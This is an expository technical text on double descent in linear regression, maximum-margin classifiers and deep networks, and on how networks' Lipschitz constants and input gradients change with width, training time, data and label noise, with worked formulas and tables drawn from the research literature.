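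Kim and colleagues also designed a version of self-attention that has a finite global constant. It computes the attention weights from the squared distance between two elements instead of their product, and transforms both elements with the same matrix. For Euclidean distance, their bound on the constant still grows with the sequence length N, roughly as √N·log N. Standard transformers don't use this version, so Khromov and Singh report only sampled values for their vision transformers, with no upper bound for comparison.

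## Double descent of test error in solvable models and trained networks

In linear regression, the score g(x) = w·x has gradient w at every input, so its Lipschitz constant L is exactly the length of the weight vector and does not have to be estimated. If the labels are pure noise, L² equals the excess test error, and both peak at the interpolation threshold.

### Fitting pure noise

Suppose that each input consists of p independent standard Gaussian numbers, called features, and that each label is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of the input. The best predictor always outputs 0 and has an expected squared error of 1. A weight vector w has an expected squared error of 1 + ‖w‖² on new data, because w·x is independent of the new label and has variance ‖w‖². The excess over the best possible error is therefore ‖w‖², which is the square of the linear predictor's Lipschitz constant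 L.

Least squares chooses the w with the smallest squared error on n training examples. If p is less than n, there is only one such w, and it generally doesn't fit the labels exactly. Write the training inputs as the rows of a matrix, so that each column holds the n values of one feature. Let c be the part of a column that the other p − 1 columns cannot reproduce. Least squares obtains that feature's weight by fitting the labels with c alone, so the weight has variance 1/‖c‖². The vector c is Gaussian in the n − p + 1 dimensions that the other columns leave free, and the average of 1/‖c‖² in k dimensions is 1/(k − 2). Adding up the p weights gives

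expected L² = p / (n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2.

If p is greater than n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training labels exactly. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the shortest of them, the minimum-norm solution, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, recall. The same argument now works with rows instead of columns. The other n − 1 training inputs leave p − n + 1 dimensions free for each example, so

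expected L² = n / (p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

The expectation is infinite when p is within 1 of n. Both formulas are special cases of a theorem in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019). With n = 100, the formulas give the following values.

| Features p | Training error | Expected L² (excess test error) | L × √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 7.1 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 10 | 30 |
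| 110 | 0 | 11.1 | 35 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.01 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 | 10.5 |

Near the threshold, a training example may be almost indistinguishable from a combination of the others. The model can then fit its label only with very large weights, which disturb the predictions everywhere else. With 1,000 features, each example can differ from combinations of the others in hundreds of dimensions, so small weights are enough. The models with 200 and 50 features have almost equal test errors, although the first fits all of the noise and the second fits half of it.

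A Gaussian input with p features has a length of about √p, so inputs get longer as features are added, whereas an image stays the same size when a network gets wider. The last column corrects for this by rescaling every input to a length of about 1, which multiplies L by √p. The peak and the second descent remain, but the rescaled constant levels off at √n = 10, above its value at p = 50. This limit agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness. A linear model has one parameter per input dimension, so their lower bound, without its constants, is √n at every size.

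### A smaller constant can mean a larger error

Now let the labels contain a signal: y = β·x + noise, where ‖β‖² = 4 and the noise still has variance 1. Below the threshold, the excess test error is the same as before, and the expected L² is larger by 4 because the weights now include the signal. Above the threshold,

excess test error = 4(1 − n/p) + n/(p − n − 1),

expected L² = 4n/p + n/(p − n − 1).

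The minimum-norm solution is a linear combination of the n training inputs. These span n of the p dimensions, so on average they capture only a fraction n/p of the squared length of β.

| Features p | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Excess test error | Expected L² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 5.02 |
| 110 | 0.36 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 14.7 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.01 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
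| 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.71 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.96 | 0.01 | 3.97 | 0.05 |

As the number of features grows from 200 to 10,000, L² falls by a factor of 60 while the test error rises by almost a third. The weights are shrinking towards zero, and a model with zero weights has an excess error of 4. Training error doesn't reveal the rise, because every model from p = 110 upwards fits its training data perfectly. In this family of models, a smaller Lipschitz constant helps only when it comes from fitting less noise rather than from losing the signal.

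Hastie and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. If the signal's variance is no greater than the noise's, interpolating models of every size do worse than always predicting 0, and the second descent only brings them closer to that predictor. With a stronger signal, test error above the threshold is lowest at a particular size, here p = 2n, but that model still does worse than one with 50 features.

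Large models do better when additional features carry information that smaller models lack. Belkin, Hsu and Xu analyse a regression with 100 relevant features, 40 examples, a signal of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.04. The model uses a random subset of the features, and the missing ones act as extra noise. Its expected squared error is 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20, 25.7 with 38 and 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model is best. The advantage disappears if the modeller knows which features matter. If the squared coefficients fall as 1/j² and the modeller adds the features with the largest coefficients first, their formula gives a minimum error of about 0.12 with 14 features.

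In a model that Hastie and colleagues consider closer to neural networks, every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, so adding features improves the estimate of those variables. In natural settings, the test error keeps falling as p grows beyond n.

### Maximum-margin classifiers

The pure-noise formulas also hold for random labels of +1 or −1, which have mean 0 and variance 1. An interpolating regression then gives every training point an output margin of exactly 1. Dividing this margin by the typical L gives a normalised margin of 0.3 at p = 110 and 3 at p = 1,000. At either size, the sign of the score is right only half the time on new data, so the classification error stays constant even though the squared error has a second descent.

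Classification also has a different threshold, because a classifier only has to get the signs right. Cover showed that a hyperplane through the origin separates n randomly labelled points in p dimensions with the same probability as getting at most p − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For n = 100, this is about 2% at p = 40 and 98% at p = 60, so the threshold is at p = n/2 instead of p = n.

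Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, calculate the test error of the maximum-margin classifier beyond the threshold when n and p are both large. Among weight vectors of length 1, the maximum-margin classifier is the one whose smallest output margin on the training set is largest. Since L = 1, the ratio of this margin to the Lipschitz constant is exactly the smallest distance from a training point to the decision boundary. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, converges to this classifier's direction whenever the data are separable.

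The margin is zero at the threshold and grows with every feature added after that. In the simplest case, where the features are independent and the labels depend on all of them, the test error also grows, from below 50% at the threshold towards 50% as p/n increases. There is no second descent, because classification error cannot become infinite at the threshold and so doesn't have to fall after it.

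Most of the margin comes from memorising individual inputs, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. When p is much larger than n, we can multiply each training input by its label, add up the results and rescale the sum to length 1. The resulting vector gives every training point a margin of about p/√(np) = √(p/n), whatever the labels are.

Montanari and colleagues compare the true error with a standard margin bound, which for independent features is 4√(p/n) divided by the margin. The margin is always smaller than √(p/n), so the bound exceeds 4. The bound also falls as features are added, while the true error rises.

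They then change the task so that only the first 800 features matter, with 400 training examples. Test error now falls after the threshold until p reaches 800, then rises again, but the margin rises throughout. In their random-features model with ReLU units, the error falls steadily and the margin grows as the fixed random layer gets wider, as the margin explanation predicts. The formulas for this case rest on a conjecture that random nonlinear features behave like Gaussian ones, and simulations with a few hundred inputs closely match the formulas. However, the margin bound remains above 4 here too.

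Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, calculate the test error on both sides of the threshold where the training data become linearly separable. Below the threshold, gradient descent converges to the ordinary logistic-regression solution, and above it to the maximum-margin classifier. The model uses only p of the relevant features, so increasing p reduces the unexplained variation. As p grows, the test error first follows a U-shape, peaks at the threshold, and then falls again.

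Beyond the threshold, the test error depends on how informative the later features are. If all features are equally informative, the error is lowest above the threshold. If later features are less informative, the error can pass through a second U. In one setting, for example, the first 3n features contain 94% of the signal, so almost everything added later is noise. The margin divided by √(p/n) keeps rising through this second U, so it can't be used to locate the minimum.

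In these models, the margin indicates how far the data are past the point where they become separable. Whether test error falls as the margin grows depends on what the added features contribute.

### Double descent in trained networks

The peak in test error was observed before it was called double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces the first theoretical results to Opper and colleagues, who varied the number of examples instead of the number of features, and credits Duin with the first double descent curves for features of real data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) dates Opper's work to about three decades before the 2019 papers and shows double descent in a linear model and a ResNet-18.

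Belkin and colleagues made the pattern widely known with experiments on several types of model. They fitted random-features models to 10,000 MNIST digits by minimum-norm least squares. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had no predictive ability, and fell below its earlier minimum as more features were added. The length of the coefficient vector peaked at the same place, as in the linear example. They also fitted ten points on a line with random ReLU features. The coefficient vector had a scaled length of 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the larger model drew a visibly smoother curve.

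Optimisation was unreliable for networks with both layers trained. Small networks often get stuck at poor solutions, so a larger network can end up with a higher training error than a smaller one. To prevent this, they started each network below the threshold from the weights of the next smaller one, and started those above it from random weights. The procedure therefore changed where they expected the peak, which could have created or exaggerated it. As a check, they repeated the MNIST experiment with random initial weights at every size. The results were much noisier, but the peak was still there.

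Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the peak in larger networks. They varied the width of ResNet-18 and a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and of transformers on translation between English and German or French. They trained for up to 4,000 passes over the images, much longer than usual. To add label noise, they replaced a fraction of the training labels with random wrong ones.

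| Setting | Added label noise | Test error near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | None | Plateau |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Yes | Peak, growing with the noise |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | None | Peak |
| Five-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | None | Peak |
| Transformer, German–English translation | None | Peak |

Label noise, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and additional examples all make the training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. These shifts are better evidence for the role of the threshold than a single curve, because a peak caused by a peculiarity of one width would not move. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations also had a clear peak in test error under attack, even without label noise.

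Nakkiran and colleagues explain the peak much as Belkin and colleagues do, and add that a network at the threshold is very sensitive to wrong labels, while a larger one can fit them with less harm to its test error. They support this with the finding that averaging several networks helped most near the threshold. They describe the mechanism in deep networks as an open question, and measurements are needed to determine whether the Lipschitz constant of such a network peaks along with its test error.

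### Longer training and more data

Because the threshold depends on training time as well as size, Nakkiran and colleagues measure the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. They hypothesise that making a procedure more complex lowers test error when its effective complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, n, and may raise it when the two are close. The hypothesis is informal because they chose the cutoff for "almost no" training error, 10%, by rule of thumb and cannot predict how wide the critical range around n is.

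A large network starts training with low effective complexity and passes through the critical range as it learns. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, the test error of large ResNets fell, rose as they began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Medium-sized networks only just reached the threshold by the end of training, so their error followed a U-shape and stopping early was best. The error of the smallest networks fell throughout. For large networks, a measurement taken at a single point in training may therefore fall on either side of the peak.

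More data can also increase test error, because it moves the interpolation threshold towards larger models. For some transformer sizes, training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave worse translations than training on 4,000. For a range of widths, training convolutional networks on four times as many images did not reduce the error.

*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies the same effect with a fixed number of features. In the example with a signal, a model with p = 110 has an excess error of 3.0 with 50 training examples, 11.5 with 100 and 1.0 with 220. The model interpolates the first two training sets but not the third, so more data helps again once the model can no longer fit every example exactly.

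### Counting parameters along two axes

Belkin and colleagues also reported double descent in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They first increased the number of leaves in a tree until it fitted the training data. A single tree cannot usefully grow beyond that point, so they then increased the number of trees and plotted both stages on one axis.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that this change of axis produces the second descent. Adding leaves makes a tree more flexible, while averaging more trees makes the prediction smoother. Test error follows a familiar curve when plotted against the number of leaves or the number of trees alone, and switching from adding leaves to adding trees at a different point moves the peak. They make the same argument about boosting and about linear regression on random features.

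In linear regression the change of axis is less obvious, because the experimenter only adds features. Up to p = n, each new feature gives the model another direction in which to fit the labels. After that, the number of directions stays at n, and new features only change those directions.

Curth and colleagues replace the parameter count with an effective number of parameters, based on how strongly predictions at new inputs depend on individual training labels. Plotted against this measure, the curves return to conventional shapes. For the pure-noise example, the effective number equals n times the expected L², which is 102 at p = 50, 1,111 at p = 110 and 11 at p = 1,000, so the largest model is the simplest by this measure. Test error rises linearly with the effective number.

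The argument removes the conflict with classical statistics, but not the peak in test error seen when adding features or widening a network. It concerns models other than deep networks, though *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* cites it as a reason to doubt that parameter count measures complexity well in deep networks.

### When the peak disappears

Penalising large weights can remove the peak. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) prove that for certain linear regressions, the best penalty on ‖w‖² makes test error fall steadily as either the model or the training set grows. They also found that a tuned penalty reduced the peak in neural networks.

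In the example with a signal, the expected error at p = 100 is infinite without a penalty, but with the best penalty the excess error is about 1.6. This lies between the penalised values for p = 50 and p = 200, which are about 0.7 and 2.6, so no peak remains. However, the penalised model no longer fits its training labels exactly, so the result doesn't explain why some interpolating models predict better than others.

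Early stopping has a similar effect, because it ends training before the network has fitted the noise. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, describes a peak that occurs without early stopping or regularisation. That is slightly too strict, since the translation models had a peak even with label smoothing, a mild form of regularisation that discourages overconfident predictions.

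Belkin and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the peak for so long because of these habits and because it is narrow. Researchers who try only a few widths can easily miss it.

Recent experiments confirm that label noise matters. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports no epoch-wise double descent without added noise, but finds it at 10% noise and more clearly at 20%. According to *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), noise also moves the peak to larger networks, and a peak at the threshold does not always occur in deep learning. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) cites earlier findings that using different learning rates for different layers can weaken the epoch-wise peak, and that a peak can also appear as more of a network's weights are pruned.

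Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, tested whether the peak comes from relying on a single trained network. They trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. For comparison, they also trained with random noise added to each step, so that the weights kept changing among plausible values instead of settling on one set, and averaged the class probabilities over many of these sets. With 20% label noise, ordinary networks had a clear peak in test loss near the threshold, while the averaged predictions had no pronounced peak.

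With completely random labels, the difference was much larger. At a width close to the threshold, the ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.66, which corresponds to giving the actual label a probability of about 0.02%. The averaged predictions had a loss of 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10. This is the loss from giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, and no predictor can do better on random labels. As in the linear example with random labels, the peak appears only in the loss, because the classification error is 90% whatever the network predicts.

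The averaged networks also had a Gaussian prior on their weights, which penalises large weights, so the comparison changes two things at once. Cheng and Spiegel therefore also averaged ordinary networks. With 20% label noise, classification error rose between two widths near the peak, but averaging at least 32 networks made it fall instead. With random labels, averaging 16 did not remove the rise in loss. Averaging explains part of the improvement, and the penalty may explain some of the rest.

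Theorems about the peak in deep networks are still rare. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) points out that an upper bound with a peak does not imply that the error itself has one. It proves that the test error of multilayer networks trained with a particular weight penalty has a peak, but the proof needs an extra assumption about the function to be learned.

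The peak is usually absent in the largest modern networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how vision transformers improve with size, nor in language models, and suggests early stopping and stochastic gradient descent as possible reasons. A simpler reason may apply to language models, which are typically trained on each piece of text only a few times and never fit their training data perfectly. These models stay below the interpolation threshold at every size researchers compare, so their smooth improvement with size is consistent with double descent but is not evidence for it.

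## Lipschitz constants measured as networks grow

In linear regression on pure noise, the Lipschitz constant L and the test error peak at the same model size. Two studies from 2023 found the same pattern in deep networks, where researchers can only estimate L. The estimates rose with network width until the networks could just fit their training data, then fell, much as test error did.

### The peak near the interpolation threshold

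Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s of 64 widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Width is the number of filters in the first stage, and each later stage has twice as many as the one before. They corrupted up to 20% of the training labels. They left out weight decay, batch normalisation and every other explicit regulariser so that these could not account for differences between widths. The convolutional networks trained for 500 epochs (passes over the training data) and the ResNets for 4,000.

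Their estimate is the root-mean-square Jacobian norm of the logits over all training images. Both this estimate and the product bound rose until the interpolation threshold and fell beyond it. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, the threshold was at width 14 for the convolutional networks and width 5 for the ResNets. By their listed parameter counts, these widths correspond to about 76,000 and 69,000 parameters, or roughly one and a half per training image. The n × K rule of Belkin and colleagues would have put the threshold at 500,000 parameters.

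The root-mean-square norm also peaked near the threshold on test images and on several kinds of random-noise images, so the pattern extends beyond the training points. Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. For translation transformers, Gamba and colleagues instead measured the input gradient of the loss. This is weaker evidence because that gradient shrinks as a model fits its data better, even if the network itself is no less steep. The same three researchers had reported the link between the Lipschitz constant and double descent in an earlier workshop paper, *Overparameterization Implicitly Regularizes Input-Space Smoothness*.

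Khromov and Singh tracked the sampled maximum, the average Jacobian norm and the product bound. On CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 groups, all three, like the test loss, rose until the threshold and then fell. They report similar trends for fully connected networks on MNIST1D, for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST with 10% of the labels shuffled, and for vision transformers, which have no finite product bound. The table gives their sampled maxima for one run of the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, without added label noise.

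| Width | Parameters | Parameters per training image | Sampled maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 0.2 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 0.4 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 0.8 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 3.1 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 6.9 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 12.2 | 106 |

Khromov and Singh expect the threshold to be where the number of parameters equals the number of training images, which is between widths 11 and 12. The table has no widths between 10 and 20, so the peak in this run could be anywhere from 7 to 20.

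The sampled maximum falls sevenfold from width 10 to width 40, more than the factor of about three by which sampling underestimated the maximum found by search in smaller networks. It falls only 1.6-fold from width 20 to width 40, and the widest network is only 1.4 times smoother than the narrowest, so these figures are good evidence for a peak but weak evidence about the networks on either side of it. Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound on L is proportional to √(n/p) for n examples and p parameters, and would allow L to halve between widths 20 and 40.

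Khromov and Singh argue that tracking a lower and an upper bound together confines the true Lipschitz constant, L, to a range. When both bounds fall, L probably falls too, but it doesn't have to. If L is between 100 and 10,000 in one network and between 50 and 5,000 in another, either network could have the larger L.

### Whether the scale of the output explains the peak

Von Berg and colleagues regard the Lipschitz constant of the score function, L, as uninformative about a classifier when taken alone, because rescaling the scores changes L but no prediction. The objection applies to both studies, since neither divides L by the output margin and most of their networks were trained with cross-entropy, which keeps increasing the margin and L together. If networks near the threshold only had larger scores, L would peak there even if the decision boundary were equally far from the data at every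 width.

Squared error provides a partial check. Its targets are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so an interpolating network has an output margin of 1 at every training point. Dividing the margin by L therefore gives 1/L, which rises as L falls. Khromov and Singh also found the peak with squared error, in fully connected networks on MNIST1D and in networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The check works only at or above the threshold, because smaller networks don't fit their targets exactly and can have margins below 1. The results also cover only small networks and rely on estimates of L.

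In the cross-entropy networks of Gamba and colleagues, confidence (how close the predicted probabilities came to the training labels) rose steadily with width. A classifier needs a large output margin to be confident, so margins were probably still growing beyond the threshold while the Jacobian norm fell. The normalised margin would then have increased more than the fall in the norm alone suggests. Below the threshold, confidence and the Jacobian norm both rose, so the normalised margin could have risen or fallen. Average confidence is only a rough guide to the margin because it barely changes once most probabilities are near 1.

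Training time could also distort the comparison. Khromov and Singh stopped each CIFAR-10 network when the gradient of its training loss became small, which took between 500 and 5,000 epochs. L grows during training, and wide networks may have stopped earlier because they fit their data faster. Late in the training of their width-20 network, the sampled maximum grew roughly as the number of epochs to the power 0.29. At that rate, ten times as many epochs would only double it, so shorter training cannot explain a sevenfold fall. Gamba and colleagues trained every network in a family for the same number of epochs and still found the peak.

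### From flat minima to small input gradients

Measurements alone don't explain why wider networks are smoother. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says a complete theory of double descent is still elusive. For deep networks, one proposed explanation starts from an inequality that Ma and Ying derived for a network with a single output in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021).

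The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁. Let u be the gradient of the network's output f with respect to the product W₁x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀu, and the gradient with respect to the first-layer weights is uxᵀ, whose size is ‖u‖·‖x‖. Therefore

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖u‖ = (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖gradient of f with respect to W₁‖.

For example, the score 5·relu(3x) has slope 15 with respect to x at x = 2. Its slope with respect to the weight 3 is 5 × 2 = 10, so the inequality gives a bound of 3/2 × 10 = 15, which equals the true slope. In general, if small changes to the first layer barely affect the output, small changes to the input cannot affect it much either, unless W₁ is large or the input is short.

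The next step connects the weight gradients to sharpness. Suppose the loss is half the average squared error and the network fits every example exactly. The Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, normally has one part that depends on the errors and one that does not. At an exact fit the errors are zero, and what remains gives

Tr(H) = average over training points of ‖∇f with respect to all weights‖².

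The trace Tr(H) adds up the curvatures in all directions. Combining the two results gives

average ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / min ‖xᵢ‖²) · Tr(H).

At a flat minimum, the network therefore has small input gradients at its training points, provided W₁ is not too large. Stochastic gradient descent tends to settle in flatter minima when its steps are large and its batches small, so ordinary training could favour smooth functions in this way. Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using various step sizes and batch sizes. The input and weight gradients were strongly correlated across the runs, and both tended to be small when steps were large and batches small.

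Gamba and colleagues extended the inequality to later layers and measured curvature as width changed. The trace of the Hessian, the largest curvature and the noise in the gradient across batches all peaked near the interpolation threshold. Among the interpolating networks, those with higher curvature also had a larger Jacobian norm and higher test error.

Their main theorem does not explain this correlation, because it limits the input gradient of the loss instead of the network:

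(min ‖xᵢ‖² / ‖W₁‖²) · average ‖∇ₓ loss‖² ≤ 2 · (largest loss on any example) · Tr(H) + smaller terms.

When a network fits every target exactly under squared error, the loss and its input gradient are zero at every training point. The theorem then reduces to 0 ≤ 0 and does not limit how steep the network can be. Ma and Ying's inequality avoids this problem, but it assumes squared error, and Gamba and colleagues trained their image classifiers with cross-entropy.

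With cross-entropy, the loss can become flatter while the network becomes less smooth. For two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. Multiplying the last layer of a confident interpolating network by a large number makes the network steeper and the loss flatter. The observed link between curvature and the Jacobian norm therefore depends on how these networks were trained and may not hold elsewhere.

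### How the shape of the data changes the effect of flatness

Even with squared error, whether low curvature prevents overfitting depends on where the inputs lie. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose largest curvature is at most 2/η, the stability limit for gradient descent with step size η. A hidden unit active on many training inputs adds a lot of curvature, so stability keeps its weights small. A unit active on only one input adds very little, so its weights can be large. Low curvature therefore does little to stop memorisation if a hyperplane can easily separate one training point from all the others.

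On a sphere, a hyperplane can separate any one point from all the others. Liang and colleagues prove that for any n distinct inputs on the unit sphere, with any labels between −D and D, some network with at most n hidden units fits every label and has a largest curvature of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.4 would be stable there, since the curvature limit for that step size is 5.

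The same construction can produce a very steep network. For 100 points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with labels of +1 or −1, the largest curvature is at most 1.03. But a line that separates one point from its neighbours passes within 0.002 of that point. The unit's output must change from 0 at the line to +1 or −1 at the point, so the slope is at least 500. This is consistent with Ma and Ying's inequality because the first-layer weights are just as large. Flatness implies smoothness only if something else keeps those weights small.

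Liang and colleagues also compared two data sets of 2,000 inputs in 50 dimensions, one spread over a sphere and the other along 20 lines. The labels came from a quadratic function plus noise of variance 1. They trained a network on each data set, both with 1,024 hidden units and the same initial weights, and the largest curvature stayed near 5 in both. The network trained on the sphere fitted the noise within 2,000 epochs, and its squared error relative to the noise-free function was 1.02. The same error was 0.07 for the network trained on the lines, which did well because it did not readily fit the noise. The comparison is therefore about when low curvature prevents interpolation, not which interpolating networks predict well.

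Real images seem to lie somewhere between these cases. When the labels came from the same target network with added noise, gradient descent quickly fitted 30,000 Gaussian inputs but resisted overfitting 30,000 MNIST images for tens of thousands of steps. However, the theoretical guarantee for such structured data is weak. If the inputs lie in a few m-dimensional pieces, the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks as n^(−1/(2m+4)), so halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples for m = 1 and about 17 million times as many for m = 10.

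Gamba and colleagues used the same images at every width, so the shape of the data can't explain the peak they found. But data sets differ in shape, so a given level of curvature may not mean the same thing on another data set.

### How far the weights move

Gamba and colleagues also propose that large networks stay smooth because they stay close to their initial weights. An untrained network is nearly flat, with a Jacobian norm close to zero, and has to become steeper to fit its data. Networks near the threshold fit the data slowly and keep getting steeper, while much larger ones interpolate within fewer epochs and then change little. If the weights of a large network hardly change, its function should remain smooth even far from the training data.

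To test this, they divided the distance each layer's weights had moved by the layer's initial norm. For almost every layer, this ratio peaked near the threshold. Dividing by the initial norm exaggerates the fall beyond the threshold, because under the usual initialisation schemes that norm grows with the square root of the width. It roughly doubles from width 14 to width 64, so the ratio would roughly halve even if the weights moved equally far. Khromov and Singh measured the total length of the weights' path, without dividing it by anything, and found double descent there too.

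Khromov and Singh's comparison of optimisers suggests that a network's Lipschitz constant depends more on how far its weights move than on how quickly it trains. Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, needed 1,100 epochs to train a network on MNIST1D, while plain stochastic gradient descent needed 83,000. The network trained with Adam still ended with far higher Lipschitz estimates, and its weights had moved further. They connect this with earlier reports that Adam's solutions generalise worse.

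They also try to prove that the Lipschitz constant, L, grows at most in proportion to the number of training steps. The proof limits how much the outputs for any two inputs can differ, then divides by the largest distance between inputs. This limits the average slope between the two most distant inputs, but L is the steepest slope anywhere. For example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 within a thousandth of a unit and is flat elsewhere has an L of at least 1,000, even though its outputs never differ by more than 1. A valid proof would need to limit how quickly the slope changes as the weights move.

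*Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints* (2025) proves an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L when the step size eventually decays during training. In its experiments, networks trained with a constant step size were about as smooth as those trained with a decaying one, so the decay may matter more for the proof than in practice.

### Variance between training runs

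Training the same network from different random initial weights produces different functions. Under squared error, the expected test loss is the sum of a bias, which is the error of the average function, and a variance, which measures how far the individual functions spread around that average. Khromov and Singh found that for fully connected networks on MNIST1D, the bias hardly changed with width, and nearly all of the peak in test loss came from the variance.

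They then connect the variance to steepness. Each network's output at x can differ from its output at 0 by at most L‖x‖, so networks with small Lipschitz constants cannot drift far apart if they agree at 0. This leads to the bound

average variance ≤ 3 (C̄² + C²) · average ‖x‖² + 3 · (variance of the output at x = 0),

where C̄ is the Lipschitz constant of the average function and C² should be the mean squared constant of the individual networks. Khromov and Singh use the square of the mean instead, which can be too small. When they inserted their estimates, the bound followed the shape of the variance but was much larger.

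For an interpolating network of this kind, the bound is too large to be informative at any width. The networks have no bias terms, so their output at x = 0 is zero. At a training input, the output must be a vector of length 1, with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. L is therefore at least 1 divided by the length of the shortest training input, and L² times the average ‖x‖² is at least 1 unless the test inputs are unusually short. The whole bound is then at least 3, whereas a network that always outputs zero has a squared error of only 1. The argument makes it plausible that variance and L move together, but it doesn't show that a smooth interpolating network predicts well.

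### When the Lipschitz constant and test error move apart

L rose with the amount of training data, although more data normally lowers test error. Khromov and Singh trained a fully connected network with 256 hidden units on between 100 and 4,000 MNIST1D examples. The sampled maximum grew roughly as n^0.37 and the product bound as n^0.53, so forty times as much data multiplied them by about 4 and 7. The average Jacobian norm grew almost as fast as the maximum, as n^0.36. This shows that the function became steeper, and that the maximum didn't rise only because it was taken over more points. More data also brings a network of fixed size closer to its interpolation threshold, so the increase in L is consistent with the width experiments. But it means that L can't be used to compare networks trained on different amounts of data.

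L also grows during training, as the network learns to predict. On MNIST1D, the sampled maximum ended 63 times higher than it began in the 256-unit network and 40 times higher in a network with 65,536 units. Some of this growth may reflect the scale of the outputs, since Bartlett and colleagues found that the product bound kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but stopped doing so when divided by the margin. Scale is unlikely to explain all of it, because the estimates kept rising under squared error, where the targets fix the size of the outputs. In large networks trained on noisy labels, Gamba and colleagues saw test error fall, rise and fall again while the Jacobian norm only rose. They found that the norm's rate of growth followed test error better than the norm itself did.

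Depth has the opposite effect to width. Khromov and Singh trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on the 4,000 examples of MNIST1D. The number of parameters rose from 7,296 with two layers to 19,584 with five, and their fitted trend implies that the sampled maximum rose about sixfold. Before training, the sampled maximum was lower in the deeper networks. All the networks with two or more hidden layers had more parameters than training examples, so increasing the number of parameters beyond the threshold by adding layers does not make a network smoother.

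Increasing width does not always help either. In fully connected networks trained with cross-entropy on MNIST1D, the product bound fell after the threshold but rose again at very large widths. Khromov and Singh note that the test loss seems to rise there too, so L and test loss do not clearly disagree. They suggest a connection with triple descent, in which some models have another peak in test loss when the number of parameters is around n², where n is the number of training examples. For 4,000 examples that would be 16 million parameters, more than twice the size of their largest network.

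A network's steepness at an image is also a poor predictor of its loss on that image. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, misclassified images had high Jacobian norms more often than correctly classified ones, but the correlation between Jacobian norm and loss was only 0.03.

Label noise produces the clearest cases of a small L with poor predictions. If the labels are randomly +1 or −1 and a network is too small to memorise them, the best it can do under squared error is output about 0 everywhere, which makes L about 0 but gives no ability to predict. Khromov and Singh therefore expected L to rise with label noise for as long as a network could fit the noise, and then to fall. They shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained convolutional networks of 15 widths at each noise level. The sampled maximum did rise and then fall as noise increased, and the fall began at higher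 noise levels in wider networks. A low L in a small network may therefore mean only that the network failed to fit its data, so comparisons of L are easier to interpret among interpolating networks.

Even when all the labels were random, the sampled maximum peaked and then fell as width increased. The widest networks therefore memorised the labels more smoothly than narrower ones did, but they still did no better than chance on new images.

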